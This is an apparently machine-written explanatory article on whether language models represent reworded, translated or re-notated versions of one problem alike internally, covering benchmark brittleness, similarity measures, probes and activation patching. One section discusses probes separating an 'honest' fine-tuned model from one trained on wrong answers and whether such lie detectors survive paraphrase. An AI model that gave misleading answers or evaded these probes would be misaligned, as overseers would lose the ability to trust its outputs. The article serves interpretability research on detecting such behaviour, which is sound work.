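# Do language models process equivalent versions of a problem in the same way internally?

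## What does it mean to treat two versions of a problem as the same?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation, one small piece at a time. The same problem can be worded in many ways, and a person who understands it will usually see past the wording to the answer. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens between a model's input and its reply, study whether something comparable happens inside a language model. The answer helps us judge how far to trust a test score, since a model that solves a problem in one wording may fail in another. It also helps us judge whether a method for reading a model's internals that was developed on English sentences will work on code. Nearly all the experiments use open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. These models have between 1 and 72 billion parameters,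 the numbers a model learns in training.

### One problem in five versions

An example problem is "Mia has 27 marbles. Leo has 15 more than Mia. How many marbles does Leo have: (A) 42 or (B) 32?" The answer is 42, option A. Here are five ways to rewrite the problem.

| Version | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Mia owns 27 marbles and Leo owns 15 more than she does. How big is Leo's collection: (A) 42 or (B) 32? | 42 (A) |
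| Opposite framing | Mia has 27 marbles. Leo has 15 more than Mia. Which of these is not the number Leo has: (A) 42 or (B) 32? | 32 (B) |
| Reordered premises | Leo has 15 more marbles than Mia. Mia has 27. How many does Leo have: (A) 42 or (B) 32? | 42 (A) |
| Python code | `mia = 27; leo = mia + 15; print(leo)` | 42 |
| Isomorph | A red rope is 27 metres long. A blue rope is 15 metres longer. How many metres long is the blue rope: (A) 42 or (B) 32? | 42 (A) |

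All five versions share their content, which is the logical structure, the quantities and the sum of 42. They differ in form, which covers wording, notation, framing, names and order. The correct answer is 42 for the paraphrase, the reordered version, the code and the isomorph, although in the isomorph the 42 is in metres. The opposite framing calls for the other option, 32. It still belongs in the table because a solver needs the same sum to answer it, and anyone who knows that 42 is right can tell immediately that 32 is wrong. Two versions are equivalent when a rule gives the correct answer to one from the correct answer to the other, without the problem having to be solved again.

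A counterfactual variant fails that test. Suppose the problem added that all its numbers are in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. Seven and five then make 13 (one nine and three units), and Leo has 43 marbles instead of 42. No simple rule converts one answer to the other, because the difference comes only from the carry; 21 plus 15, which needs no carry, makes 36 in both bases. The change of base alters the problem's content. A model that gets 42 in base 10 and fails in base 9 may handle every rewording of the original and just be bad at base 9. Counterfactual tasks therefore serve a different purpose, the study of memorised procedures.

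### Isomorphs in human problem solving

Psychologists studied the same question in people half a century ago. In the three-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves disks of three sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Starting in 1974, John Hayes and Herbert Simon rewrote the puzzle as stories about three monsters with three globes. The monsters pass globes to one another in the "Monster Move" stories, while in the "Monster Change" stories each monster keeps its globe and changes its size, so each monster corresponds to a disk and each size to a peg. Every position and legal move in one puzzle has a counterpart in the other, so the shortest solution has the same length in each, with the same choices along the way.

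People nevertheless found some versions much harder than others. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, report that Monster Change took about twice as long to solve as Monster Move on average. They also cite a 1985 study by Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon in which the hardest isomorph took up to 16 times as long as the original disks and pegs. Lewis and Spoor (1993), in *Thinking With a Mouse*, report that Hayes and Simon's subjects needed less than two minutes for the Tower of Hanoi and about half an hour for Monster Change.

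New names alone do not seem to cause this. When experimenters in the 1970s replaced the missionaries and cannibals of another classic puzzle with elves and men, solution times and patterns of moves stayed the same. Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difference to working memory. To check whether a Monster Change move is legal, a person has to imagine the globe at its new size and compare it with another globe, which means holding one more item in mind than in the matching Monster Move step. Their subjects first wandered slowly through the puzzle and ended up no nearer the goal than when they started. Once they had learned the rules well enough to plan two moves ahead, they finished in a quick run of moves that looked almost identical in every version.

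Lewis and Spoor doubt that memory is the cause. They gave 26 students the puzzles, some on paper and some on a display where clicking changed a globe. Monster Change took half as long on the display. They argue that objects which change size violate people's expectations about the physical world, so people can't simulate the puzzle mentally. Only six students worked on paper, too few to settle the question. On either account, the form of a puzzle changes how people process it even when its structure stays the same.

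### What rewording does to a model's answers

With language models, researchers usually measure accuracy instead of time. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 600 multiple-choice questions from ARC, a benchmark of grade-school science. Each model answered every question twice, once in the original wording and once as reworded by the other model. The answer options did not change, and the models ran without randomness.

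| Model answering | Questions | Original accuracy | Accuracy after rewording | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

The 0.07 reflects rounding. A drop of 0.06 on 300 questions is a net loss of 18 questions. More than 18 went from right to wrong, because a minority went from wrong to right. It is uncertain how much of the loss comes from changes in wording rather than meaning. The automatic checks on the rewordings covered things like length and whether the text had changed at all, and Navarro Carranza found by hand that some rewordings had added or dropped information. Those pairs were not equivalent, so we can learn little about the model from a wrong answer to them.

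Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked equivalence more carefully in a larger study, *Same Question, Different Answers*. They had one model write several paraphrases of each question and kept only those that passed two automatic tests of equal meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the result in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Across 13 models and four benchmarks of facts and mathematics, average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points. But the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases drew conflicting answers from the same model.

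GPT-4.1 was the strongest model in the study on most of these tests. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it solved 94.0% in the original wording and 89.7% on average over all wordings, but 93.6% when only its most frequent answer to each question counted. So it answered most questions correctly in most wordings, and its failures were scattered. Faulty paraphrases may still explain some of them, though Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged. Paraphrasing affects comparisons between models less. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), accuracy also fluctuated under paraphrase, but the ranking of the models largely held.

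### How a transformer turns text into an answer

Scores like these measure a model's replies and leave open whether it processes both versions the same way internally. Understanding why requires knowing the parts of a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models.

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long and that the model learned in training. From then on there is one vector at each token position, and a stack of layers, often several dozen, modifies these vectors step by step. Each layer reads the vector at a position, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is an activation, or hidden state. If h is the activation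 at a position before a layer, the activation after that layer is

h + a + m,

where a is what the layer's attention heads contribute and m is what its MLP neurons contribute (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron).

Attention heads carry information between positions, but only from earlier ones to later ones. A head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at earlier positions, gives each a weight, and copies over a weighted mixture of their information. In the marble problem, one head might bring the 27 from Mia's sentence to the end of the question, and another might bring the 15 from Leo's. An MLP neuron works within a single position. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and, if that sum is high enough, adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron responded. A group of neurons that responds to 27 and 15 together could add a vector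 that favours 42. Researchers call a set of heads and neurons that together perform such a computation a circuit.

After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, write the step as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Z(x).

Here x is the text so far, f(x) is the final vector, and g(y) is the vector for the candidate token y. The dot product f(x) · g(y) multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, which gives y a score. Z(x) is the sum of the exponentials of all the candidates' scores, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If "A" and "B" were the only candidates, with scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The model outputs a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

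Under this formula, an answer reveals little about the computation that produced it. As Marconato and colleagues point out, two models can give every next token exactly the same probability and still represent the text differently, partly because some components of f(x) may have no effect on any comparison between tokens. Their theorems concern pairs of models. The representations of two prompts in one model can differ even more, because the answers match as long as the same token scores highest. For example, scores of 2 and 0 produce the same reply as scores of 5 and 1, and very different computations in the heads and neurons of earlier layers can lead to either pair. A model that changes its reply after a rewording may also have run almost the same computation both times, because if the scores are 1.1 and 1.0, a small change anywhere in the computation can flip the answer.

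### Three grades of invariance

"The same inside" can mean several things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. *Shared geometry* means that the activations for equivalent versions are closer together than those for different problems. *Shared information* means that the same rule can extract the content from the activations for every version. For example, a rule fitted on English questions also works on code. *Shared mechanism* means that the same attention heads and neurons cause the answer in each version.

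Two activations can be geometrically similar without encoding the answer in the same way. Take an invented activation with just two numbers, one for the topic and one for the answer. The topic number is 10 for problems about marbles and −10 for problems about trains. In English, a positive answer number means 42 and a negative one means 32, but in code the signs are reversed. The marble problem, whose answer is 42, then gives (10, 1) in English and (10, −1) in Python. These activations point in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, is 0.98. Yet the rule "positive means 42", learned on English, gives the wrong answer, 32, for the Python version.

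Now suppose the large number records the language instead of the topic, with 10 for English and −10 for code, and the answer number is 1 in both. The cosine similarity falls to −0.98, close to the minimum of −1, but both activations still contain the answer, and the rule "positive means 42" works every time.

Shared information does not guarantee a shared mechanism either. One group of neurons might write the answer number for English and another for code. Switching off the English group would then ruin the answers for English but not for code, even though a single rule reads the answer number in both. It is also possible that nothing later in the model uses the answer number, and the model produces its reply some other way. Conversely, the mechanism can be shared even when a rule from one form fails on the other. For example, the same neurons might write 1 or −1 in both forms, while code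 adds a constant 5 that a later layer subtracts. Before that subtraction, the answer number for code is 6 or 4, which is always positive, so the rule from English returns 42 for every program.

Of the three grades, only a shared mechanism means that the model runs the same computation on both versions. To establish a shared mechanism, researchers must intervene on the model, for example by replacing or switching off part of it. They can test the other two grades by recording activations alone.

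### What should stay fixed and what should change

No model could be invariant at every stage. The Python version of the marble problem has different tokens from the English one, and fewer of them, so the vectors already differ before the first layer. The order of the information also limits invariance. When the problem opens with "Leo has 15 more marbles than Mia", the 27 hasn't appeared yet, so no attention head at that point can retrieve it, and the model can only do the addition at a later position.

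Complete invariance would also make a model much less useful. The next-token probabilities depend only on the final vector. If a French and an English version of the marble problem ended in the same final vector, the model would begin its reply to both in the same way, and at least one of the two users would probably get an answer in the wrong language. A request for a single letter and a request for a worked solution would also get replies that began the same way. Information about form therefore has to persist right up to the output. Experiments can still test whether some part of the activation, in some layers, carries the content independently of form, and whether the model uses that part to reach its answer.

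Some changes of form should change the answer in a predictable way. Swapping the options in the marble problem, so that it ends "(A) 32 or (B) 42?", moves the correct letter from A to B. Mathematicians call this equivariance. A function F is invariant under a change T if F(T(x)) = F(x), and equivariant if F(T(x)) = T′(F(x)), where T′ is the matching change in the output, here the exchange of A and B. The opposite framing also changes the answer predictably, from the right option to the wrong one. A sound solver's conclusion that Leo has 42 marbles is therefore invariant, while the letter it prints is equivariant. An experiment that confuses the two can go badly wrong, because a model that always answers A has a perfectly stable output but gets the swapped version wrong every time.

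## How is sameness inside a model measured?

To compare how a model processes two versions of a problem, researchers run the model on both, record its activations and calculate a number from them. Different formulas can give opposite results on the same activations, as an example with four invented activations shows. Each activation has two coordinates. The content coordinate is +1 if the answer is 42 and −1 if it is 32, and the form coordinate is +5 if the problem is written in English and −5 if it is written in Python.

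| | English | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 42 | (1, 5) | (1, −5) |
| Answer 32 | (−1, 5) | (−1, −5) |

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and content seldom has one to itself, but the same arithmetic applies.

### Which activation to compare

Two versions of a problem rarely have the same number of tokens, so their positions have no natural one-to-one match. Most researchers use the model's internal state at the last position, the only one that can draw on the whole text. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, recorded this state at every layer for 324 short texts. The texts covered 18 reasoning concepts with three examples each, written in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps.

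However, the last token depends on the form of the problem. In Yuan and Su's example of modus ponens, the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", the English text ends with a full stop, the Python function with `None` and the formula with Q. The model also uses the last position to predict the next token, so two prompts may look alike there just because both require the same kind of reply, such as a single letter.

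The alternative is to average the activations over all positions, as Zolfaghari (2026) did in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. An average depends less on any one token, but it makes texts with the same words look alike. In Llama and many other models, the token vectors carry no information about position before the first layer, so "Leo has 15 more than Mia" and "Mia has 15 more than Leo" have almost the same average there. Yet if Mia has 27 marbles, Leo has 42 in the first case and 12 in the second.

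Sentence pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning make good controls, whichever position the researchers take activations from. "Leo has 15 more than Mia" can be reworded as "Mia has 15 fewer than Leo", which changes one word and keeps the meaning. "Mia has 15 more than Leo" uses exactly the same words as the original but means something different. If activations reflect meaning, the "fewer" sentence should be closer to the original than to "Mia has 15 more than Leo". Without such a control, high similarity between paraphrases may only reflect their shared vocabulary.

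### Cosine similarity and RSA

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity of two activations u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. For the two activations with the answer 42, (1, 5) and (1, −5), it is (1 − 25) / 26, or −0.92. For the two English activations, (1, 5) and (−1, 5), it is +0.92. So two versions of the same problem look like near opposites, and two different problems in English look almost identical. Cosine similarity tests for shared geometry, and there is none here.

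A high cosine on its own proves little either. Suppose all four activations had a third coordinate of 20, perhaps because the model adds the same large vector to every text's activation. The cosine would then be high, at 0.88, for the same content in different forms, but even higher, above 0.99, for different content in the same form. Researchers therefore need to compare the similarity of equivalent versions with that of different problems.

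Representational similarity analysis (RSA) makes this comparison for all pairs at once. The researcher fills one table, S, with the similarity of every pair of activations, and a second table, D, with 1 for each pair that shares some attribute and 0 for each pair that doesn't. The score is

RSA = ρ(S, D),

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the values in the two tables and runs from −1 to 1. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, calculated it for the output of each attention head separately, over 1,050 prompts that showed seven relations, such as "opposite of", in three formats.

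The four activations form six pairs. The two pairs that share only form have a similarity of 0.92, the two that share only content have −0.92, and the two that share neither have −1. The RSA score is 0.87 when D marks shared form. It is exactly 0 when D marks shared content, because the same-content pairs fall in the middle of the ranking. So an RSA score of 0 doesn't mean that content is missing from the activations.

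To judge whether a score could have arisen by chance, Yuan and Su used a permutation test. Their 324 texts form 52,326 pairs, but each text appears in 323 of them, so the pairs are not independent and a standard significance test would overstate the evidence. They instead shuffled the labels of the texts 1,000 times and recalculated the score each time. If k of n shuffles score at least as high as the true labels, then

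p = (k + 1) / (n + 1).

The test needs a fair number of texts. Four activations can form two groups of two in only three ways, so about a third of all shuffles reproduce the true grouping and the p-value can't fall much below a third.

Yuan and Su's concept scores peaked at only 0.10 to 0.20, depending on the model, while their form scores reached 0.43 to 0.53, all with p < 0.001. A low p-value shows that the labels are related to the activations, but shared words could explain that relationship. About 12% of Yuan and Su's same-concept pairs are also in the same form, and these pairs probably have similar wording because a program generated the texts. Excluding them would make the concept score a cleaner test.

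### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of activations. Let X be a table with one row for each problem in English, and Y a table with the same problems in Python, in the same order. The researcher first subtracts from each table its own average row. In the linear version, which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019 and Yuan and Su used,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

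Here ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 if one set of points is a rotated, mirrored or uniformly rescaled copy of the other.

Subtracting the averages removes any constant difference between the forms. In the example, the English and Python activations both become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so CKA is 1, although the RSA score for content was 0. This helps explain why Yuan and Su found concept RSA scores of 0.10 to 0.20 while CKA between forms peaked at 0.73 to 0.87 on the same texts.

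CKA ignores rotation and reflection, which is a reason to discount the higher values. If the content coordinate had the opposite sign in Python, CKA would still be 1, but a rule learned on English would fail on every program. High CKA means problems have the same arrangement in both forms, which is weaker than shared geometry and doesn't establish shared information.

CKA is also too high when there are few texts and many coordinates. With two problems it is always 1, as long as the activations for the two problems differ in each form. Yuan and Su had 54 texts in each form and up to 4,096 coordinates. Two tables of independent random numbers, each with 54 rows and 4,096 columns, would score about 0.99. Real activations vary mainly along a few directions, so the baseline score for mismatched texts is lower, but it may be well above zero. It could be measured by shuffling the rows of one table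 so that each English problem is paired with the wrong program. Yuan and Su don't report a baseline for CKA.

### Splitting the variance

A different approach is to ask how much of the variation between activations comes from content and how much from form. If every problem c appears in every form f, each activation splits into four parts:

h(c, f) = mean + C(c) + F(f) + I(c, f).

C(c) is the average for problem c over all forms, minus the overall mean. F(f) is the average for form f over all problems, minus the overall mean. I(c, f) is the interaction, which is what remains after subtracting the overall mean, C(c) and F(f). The variances of C, F and I add up to the total variance.

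In the example, content has a variance of 1 and form a variance of 25, so content accounts for 4% of the total and form for 96%. If the Python version reversed the sign of the content coordinate, each answer's average over the two forms would be zero in that coordinate, and the 4% would move from content to interaction. The content share is therefore evidence about shared information, because it counts only content that the model encodes alike across forms. But its size is a poor guide to how well the content can be read, because the sign of the content coordinate in the original example gives the answer every time, even though the share is only 4%. It is also a poor guide to importance, since a later layer may use a coordinate with a small variance and ignore one with a large variance.

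### Probes that cross from one form to another

A probe looks for shared information directly. For a choice between two answers, it usually takes the form

P(42 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where training sets the direction w and the number b. The test of invariance is to train the probe on one form and use it on another. In the example, a probe trained on English would learn w = (1, 0) or a multiple of it, and would be right on both Python programs as well.

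Researchers often score a probe by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

A probe can also learn to classify problems by their form. Suppose all the training problems with the answer 42 are in English and all those with the answer 32 are in Python. The probe is trained only on (1, 5) and (−1, −5), and the line between them gives w = (1, 5). It classifies all the training data correctly. But on a Python program with the answer 42, w · h = 1 − 25 = −24, so the probe outputs 32. It also gets the English problem with the answer 32 wrong.

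Shared vocabulary can cause the opposite error, making a probe look more abstract than it is. Yuan and Su trained probes to name the concept in one form and tested them in the others. Average accuracy was 33 to 60%, depending on the model, against 5.6% for guessing. But their Python version of modus ponens is a function named `modus_ponens`, and their structured version contains the abbreviation "MP". Their English example for the greatest common divisor contains "gcd", which other forms probably share. Some of the transfer may come from these shared labels.

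### What happens to truth and honesty probes after rewording

Zolfaghari reports one of the sharpest drops under paraphrase. She fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and the other on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe was then used to distinguish the activations of the "honest" copy from those of the "dishonest" one. Its best AUC was at least 0.9997 in every model.

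Zolfaghari then applied the same direction to 106 questions reworded by replacing words, restructuring sentences, or translating the question into another language and back. The AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, and she concludes that the direction depends heavily on how the questions are phrased.

Other results in the study make this explanation doubtful. Probes trained on TruthfulQA also worked on MMLU, a set of exam questions on quite different subjects, with AUCs of 0.91 to 1.00. A probe that relied on the wording of TruthfulQA should have failed there. Light and heavy rewording also gave almost the same AUC within each model, whereas heavier rewording should have lowered the AUC more if the probes relied on wording. Zolfaghari compares the paraphrase scores with scores from the main experiment, but she notes that the copies in the paraphrase test may have had different fine-tuning settings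 because she had lost the original computing environment. Running the same 106 questions in their original wording through the copies used in the paraphrase test would show whether the wording or the settings caused the drop.

The near-perfect AUC is also weaker evidence than it looks, because fine-tuning leaves a detectable trace whatever the data. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two further copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer. The direction of that trace was nearly perpendicular to the honesty direction, but removing the trace made the honesty probe less confident, so the two are not fully separate.

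Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, examined a different question. They trained a new probe on each altered set of statements, so a drop could not come from a failure to transfer. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on true and false statements, which they altered with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order, negation or translation into French and Spanish. To measure how unlike its training text a statement looked to the model, they used perplexity,

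PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)),

where u₁ to u_N are the statement's tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. For one family of models with public training data, Haller and colleagues confirmed that perplexity reflects how often similar word sequences occur in that data.

Probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original wording. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, both on these statements and on three other datasets. It fell about as steeply on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording. When Haller and colleagues asked the model whether each statement was true, its judgements also got worse, so the problem is not confined to the probes.

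Translation and negation complicate the link with unfamiliar text. Translation barely raised perplexity but lowered the AUC more than the other alterations did. Negation hardly changed the AUC of probes newly trained on negated statements, although other researchers had found that truth probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones. Probes thus seem able to read truth from both kinds of statement, but with a different rule for each. Researchers can detect this difference by testing a probe trained on one form on the other, rather than training a new probe for each.

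The study provides less evidence about paraphrases. Its alterations included typos, which can hide the word that makes a statement true, and the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, which few people use. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that natural rewordings would be a better test, but say they are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

### The logit lens

The logit lens reads activations without training a probe. It treats an activation from a middle layer as if it were the final one and applies the model's own last step to it:

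p_ℓ(y) = exp(N(h_ℓ) · g(y)) / Z.

Here h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ, and N is the normalisation that most models apply before the last step to bring the vector to a standard size. As before, g(y) is the vector for the candidate token y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If "42" becomes the most likely token at layer 20 for both the English problem and the Python program, the same rule recovers the answer from both, which is evidence that their activations share information.

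The lens only detects what the activation already expresses in terms of output tokens. In the example, leaving out N, suppose that g("42") − g("32") is (2, 0). The lens then gives the right answer a probability of 0.88 in both forms. If the difference were (0, 2), the lens would respond to form and give "42" the higher probability for everything in English. Middle layers may well store content in directions that only later layers convert into a token, so the lens can miss content that is present. Even when the lens shows the correct token, the model may not go on to use it.

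### What equal outputs imply

At the very end of the model, the relation between activations and outputs is exact. Let f(x) be the final vector for prompt x after normalisation, and choose any token r as a reference. Taking logarithms of the formula for next-token probabilities and subtracting gives

log p(y | x) − log p(r | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(r)),

because Z(x) cancels. If prompts x and x′ have identical next-token distributions, the left-hand side is the same for both. Therefore

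(f(x) − f(x′)) · (g(y) − g(r)) = 0 for every token y.

The vectors g(y) − g(r) form the rows of a matrix G, the centred unembedding matrix. The equation means that f(x) − f(x′) is perpendicular to every row of G. If G has full column rank, its rows span the whole space and only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so f(x) = f(x′).

This rank condition is half of what Marconato and colleagues call the diversity condition. The other half is that the final vectors of all possible texts also span the space. Marconato and colleagues need this second half to compare two different models. Two prompts in one model share the same G, so comparing them requires only the rank condition.

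The result applies only when the probabilities of all tokens match, and there are often more than 100,000 tokens. Agreement on the answer "A" only requires f(x) · (g("A") − g(y)) to be positive for every other token y, and a large region of vectors meets that condition. Nearly equal distributions don't guarantee nearly equal vectors, because the difference between the vectors can be as large as |G(f(x) − f(x′))| / s, where s is the smallest factor by which G stretches any vector and may be tiny. Even an exact match doesn't constrain the earlier layers.

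Marconato and colleagues divide a prompt into a context s and a query q, and give "Whatever follows reply with 42" and "Now reply with 42" as paraphrases of one query. In their notation, a strict definition would count q and q′ as paraphrases for a model if

p(y | s, q) = p(y | s, q′) for every context s and every token y.

By the derivation above, the final vectors for q and q′ would then be equal in every context. But this definition is of little use for testing invariance, because two equivalent questions would stop counting as paraphrases whenever a model handled them differently, and the model could never fail. A useful test has to define equivalence by the problems themselves.

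### Activation patching and transplanted answers

Activation patching changes the computation itself, so it can provide evidence of a shared mechanism. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves an activation, then runs it on a target prompt, replaces the corresponding activation with the saved one and lets the model continue. Let m be the score of the source's answer minus the score of the target's. The recovery score is

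R = (m_patched − m_target) / (m_source − m_target).

If m is 4 for the source, −2 for the target and 2.5 after patching, R is 4.5 / 6, or 0.75. R is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully reproduces the source's preference.

Opiełka and colleagues used a simpler score without the division. They gave the model examples of a relation, such as "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?", and a corrupted version that began "House → Cold, Eagle → Small". They then inserted a head's average output from intact prompts into the corrupted run and measured how much the probability of the right word, "Dirty", increased. An increase from 0.1 to 0.3 is a full recovery if the intact prompt gives 0.3, but only a quarter if it gives 0.9. The division makes such cases comparable, but is unreliable when the intact and corrupted scores are close.

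A high recovery score can still be misleading, because the patch may only copy the answer across. Suppose the source is an English problem with the answer 42 and the target is a Python program with the answer 32. Replacing the whole vector at the last position after the last layer always gives R = 1 for the next token, even if English and Python use entirely separate circuits, because the next-token prediction depends only on that vector. In the layers just before, the English circuit may already have finished computing the answer, so a high score there shows at most that both forms encode their answers in a compatible way.

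Yuan and Su's patching test has a different weakness, because a patch that does nothing gets a perfect score. They took the last-token activation for a concept in one form, inserted it into the run for the same concept in another form, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Replacing the whole activation preserved 44 to 56% of them. Replacing only the ten directions that best separated the concepts, averaged over forms, preserved 90 to 96%, but replacing ten random directions preserved even more, about 99%.

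Patching content directions between equivalent texts may change very little. Copying the content coordinate of (1, 5) into (1, −5), for example, changes nothing because both coordinates are 1. Yuan and Su respond that removing their ten directions does alter the output, so the model must use them. This is evidence that the directions matter, but not that both forms use them for the same computation. Their texts also include the conclusions, so the test measures what the model would write after the reasoning is over. A more demanding test would use a source with different content. For example, copying the −1 from (−1, 5) into (1, −5) should change the answer from 42 to 32.

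An even better design makes the patched model give an answer that neither run would produce alone. Suppose that in the English source problem Mia has 30 marbles and Leo has 8 more, so the answer is 38, while the target Python program adds 15 to 27 and gets 42. The researcher transplants only the activation that carries Mia's number, putting it in place of the program's 27. If the model answers 38, the patch has transferred the finished answer. If it answers 45, the model has used the 30 from the English text in the program's addition (30 + 15). To show that the same components do the addition in both forms, the researcher would still have to find the heads and neurons that perform it in English, switch them off, and check that the model also fails on the Python program but can still do unrelated tasks.

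## Do equivalent problems get similar activations?

Equivalent problems usually don't get similar activations if similarity is measured by distance alone. The activations for one problem written in two notations tend to be further apart than those for two different problems in the same notation. But the activations still contain information about the problem, and a rule learned on one notation can often extract it from the activations for another. The main evidence comes from three studies, on logic circuits, short examples of reasoning and step-by-step deductions.

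### One hundred circuits in fifteen notations

In *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 100 questions about logic circuits with 5 or 6 inputs and 12 to 16 gates. A gate is a simple rule such as AND, which outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. Each question asks how many of a circuit's outputs would change if one particular input were flipped. A program wrote every question in 15 notations, and accuracy varied widely across the notations.

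| Notation | Qwen3-32B accuracy (%) | GPT-5-chat accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean formulas | 100 | 100 |
| Netlist (a hardware description) | 92.5 | 100 |
| English | 88.8 | 100 |
| Reverse Polish (operators after inputs) | 71.3 | 72.1 |
| Matrix of connections | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Petri net (tokens moving between places) | 13.8 | 20.8 |
| Signal trace (gate values over time) | 12.5 | 20.4 |

The notations in Yang and colleagues' examples aren't strictly equivalent, although the paper describes them that way. The signal trace gives one gate as the OR of 1, 0 and 1 without naming the wires that carry those values, so a reader can't tell what flipping an input would do. We can therefore learn little about the model from low accuracy on the signal trace. The compact gate notation uses the letter N for NOT, NAND and NOR. NAND and NOR give opposite outputs for inputs of 1 and 0, so a reader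 can't always reconstruct the circuit.

To compare the notations internally, Yang and colleagues averaged Qwen3-32B's activations over the tokens of each text and tested how tightly the averages clustered by notation. One of their measures is the silhouette score. For a text whose average distance is a to texts in its own notation and b to texts in the nearest other notation, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

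A score of 0.93 means a is 7% of b. The other measure is the share of the total variance that lies between notations.

| Layer | Silhouette score | Variance between notations | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (token vectors) | 0.944 | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| 16 | at least 0.82 | at least 82% | at most 18% |
| 32 | 0.943 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 48 | at least 0.82 | at least 82% | at most 18% |
| 64 (last) | 0.931 | 96.8% | 3.2% |

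Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining 3.2% at the last layer to logical content, but this figure also includes the interaction between content and form, so the part shared across notations is at most 3.2%. They conclude that the model represents each notation in its own subspace and never merges these subspaces.

### Why these averages favour form

The clusters already exist at layer 0, where the model has only looked up the token vectors. Notation accounts for 97.8% of the variance there. The clusters would form even if the circuits were all written the same way, because every prompt in the published examples opens with a sentence that names its notation.

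Averaging over positions dilutes the differences between circuits. In a 500-token prompt, changing one AND token to OR moves the average at layer 0 by only 1/500 of the difference between the two token vectors, while the notation affects tokens throughout the prompt. Prompts average about 250 to 2,000 tokens, depending on the notation, and the question comes at the end, so only the last few dozen positions can contain information about which input to flip.

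The last layer adds another bias because its activations are used to predict the next token. The next token is often a 0 or a 1 in a matrix and a bracket in Lisp notation, so an average over the last layer partly reflects which tokens the notation uses. Skean, Arefin and colleagues found in *Layer by Layer* that middle layers gave more useful features than the last one on 32 tasks that represent a whole text as a vector. But for the circuits, moving from layer 64 to layer 32 only raises the remaining variance from 3.2% to 5.0%. The labels, the averaging and the similarity of the circuits probably matter more than the choice of layer.

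The share of variance explained by content or notation depends on the problems chosen as well as on the model. All 100 problems use circuits with the same few gates and the same kind of question, while the 15 notations were designed to differ. If half the problems had been about marbles, content would have explained a larger share, even with the same model.

Separate clusters also don't explain the wrong answers. Boolean formulas, netlists and English have separate clusters too, yet Qwen3-32B solves 89 to 100% of the problems in those notations. Yang and colleagues nevertheless treat the clusters as direct evidence that the way a problem is expressed limits performance. They also calculated an index of how strongly the model's attention concentrates on the important parts of the circuit. The index was lowest for Petri nets, at 0.111, which fits the model's poor results there. But it was higher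 for partial truth tables (0.392), where accuracy was 21%, than for Boolean formulas (0.370), where accuracy was 100%.

### How content stays readable when form dominates

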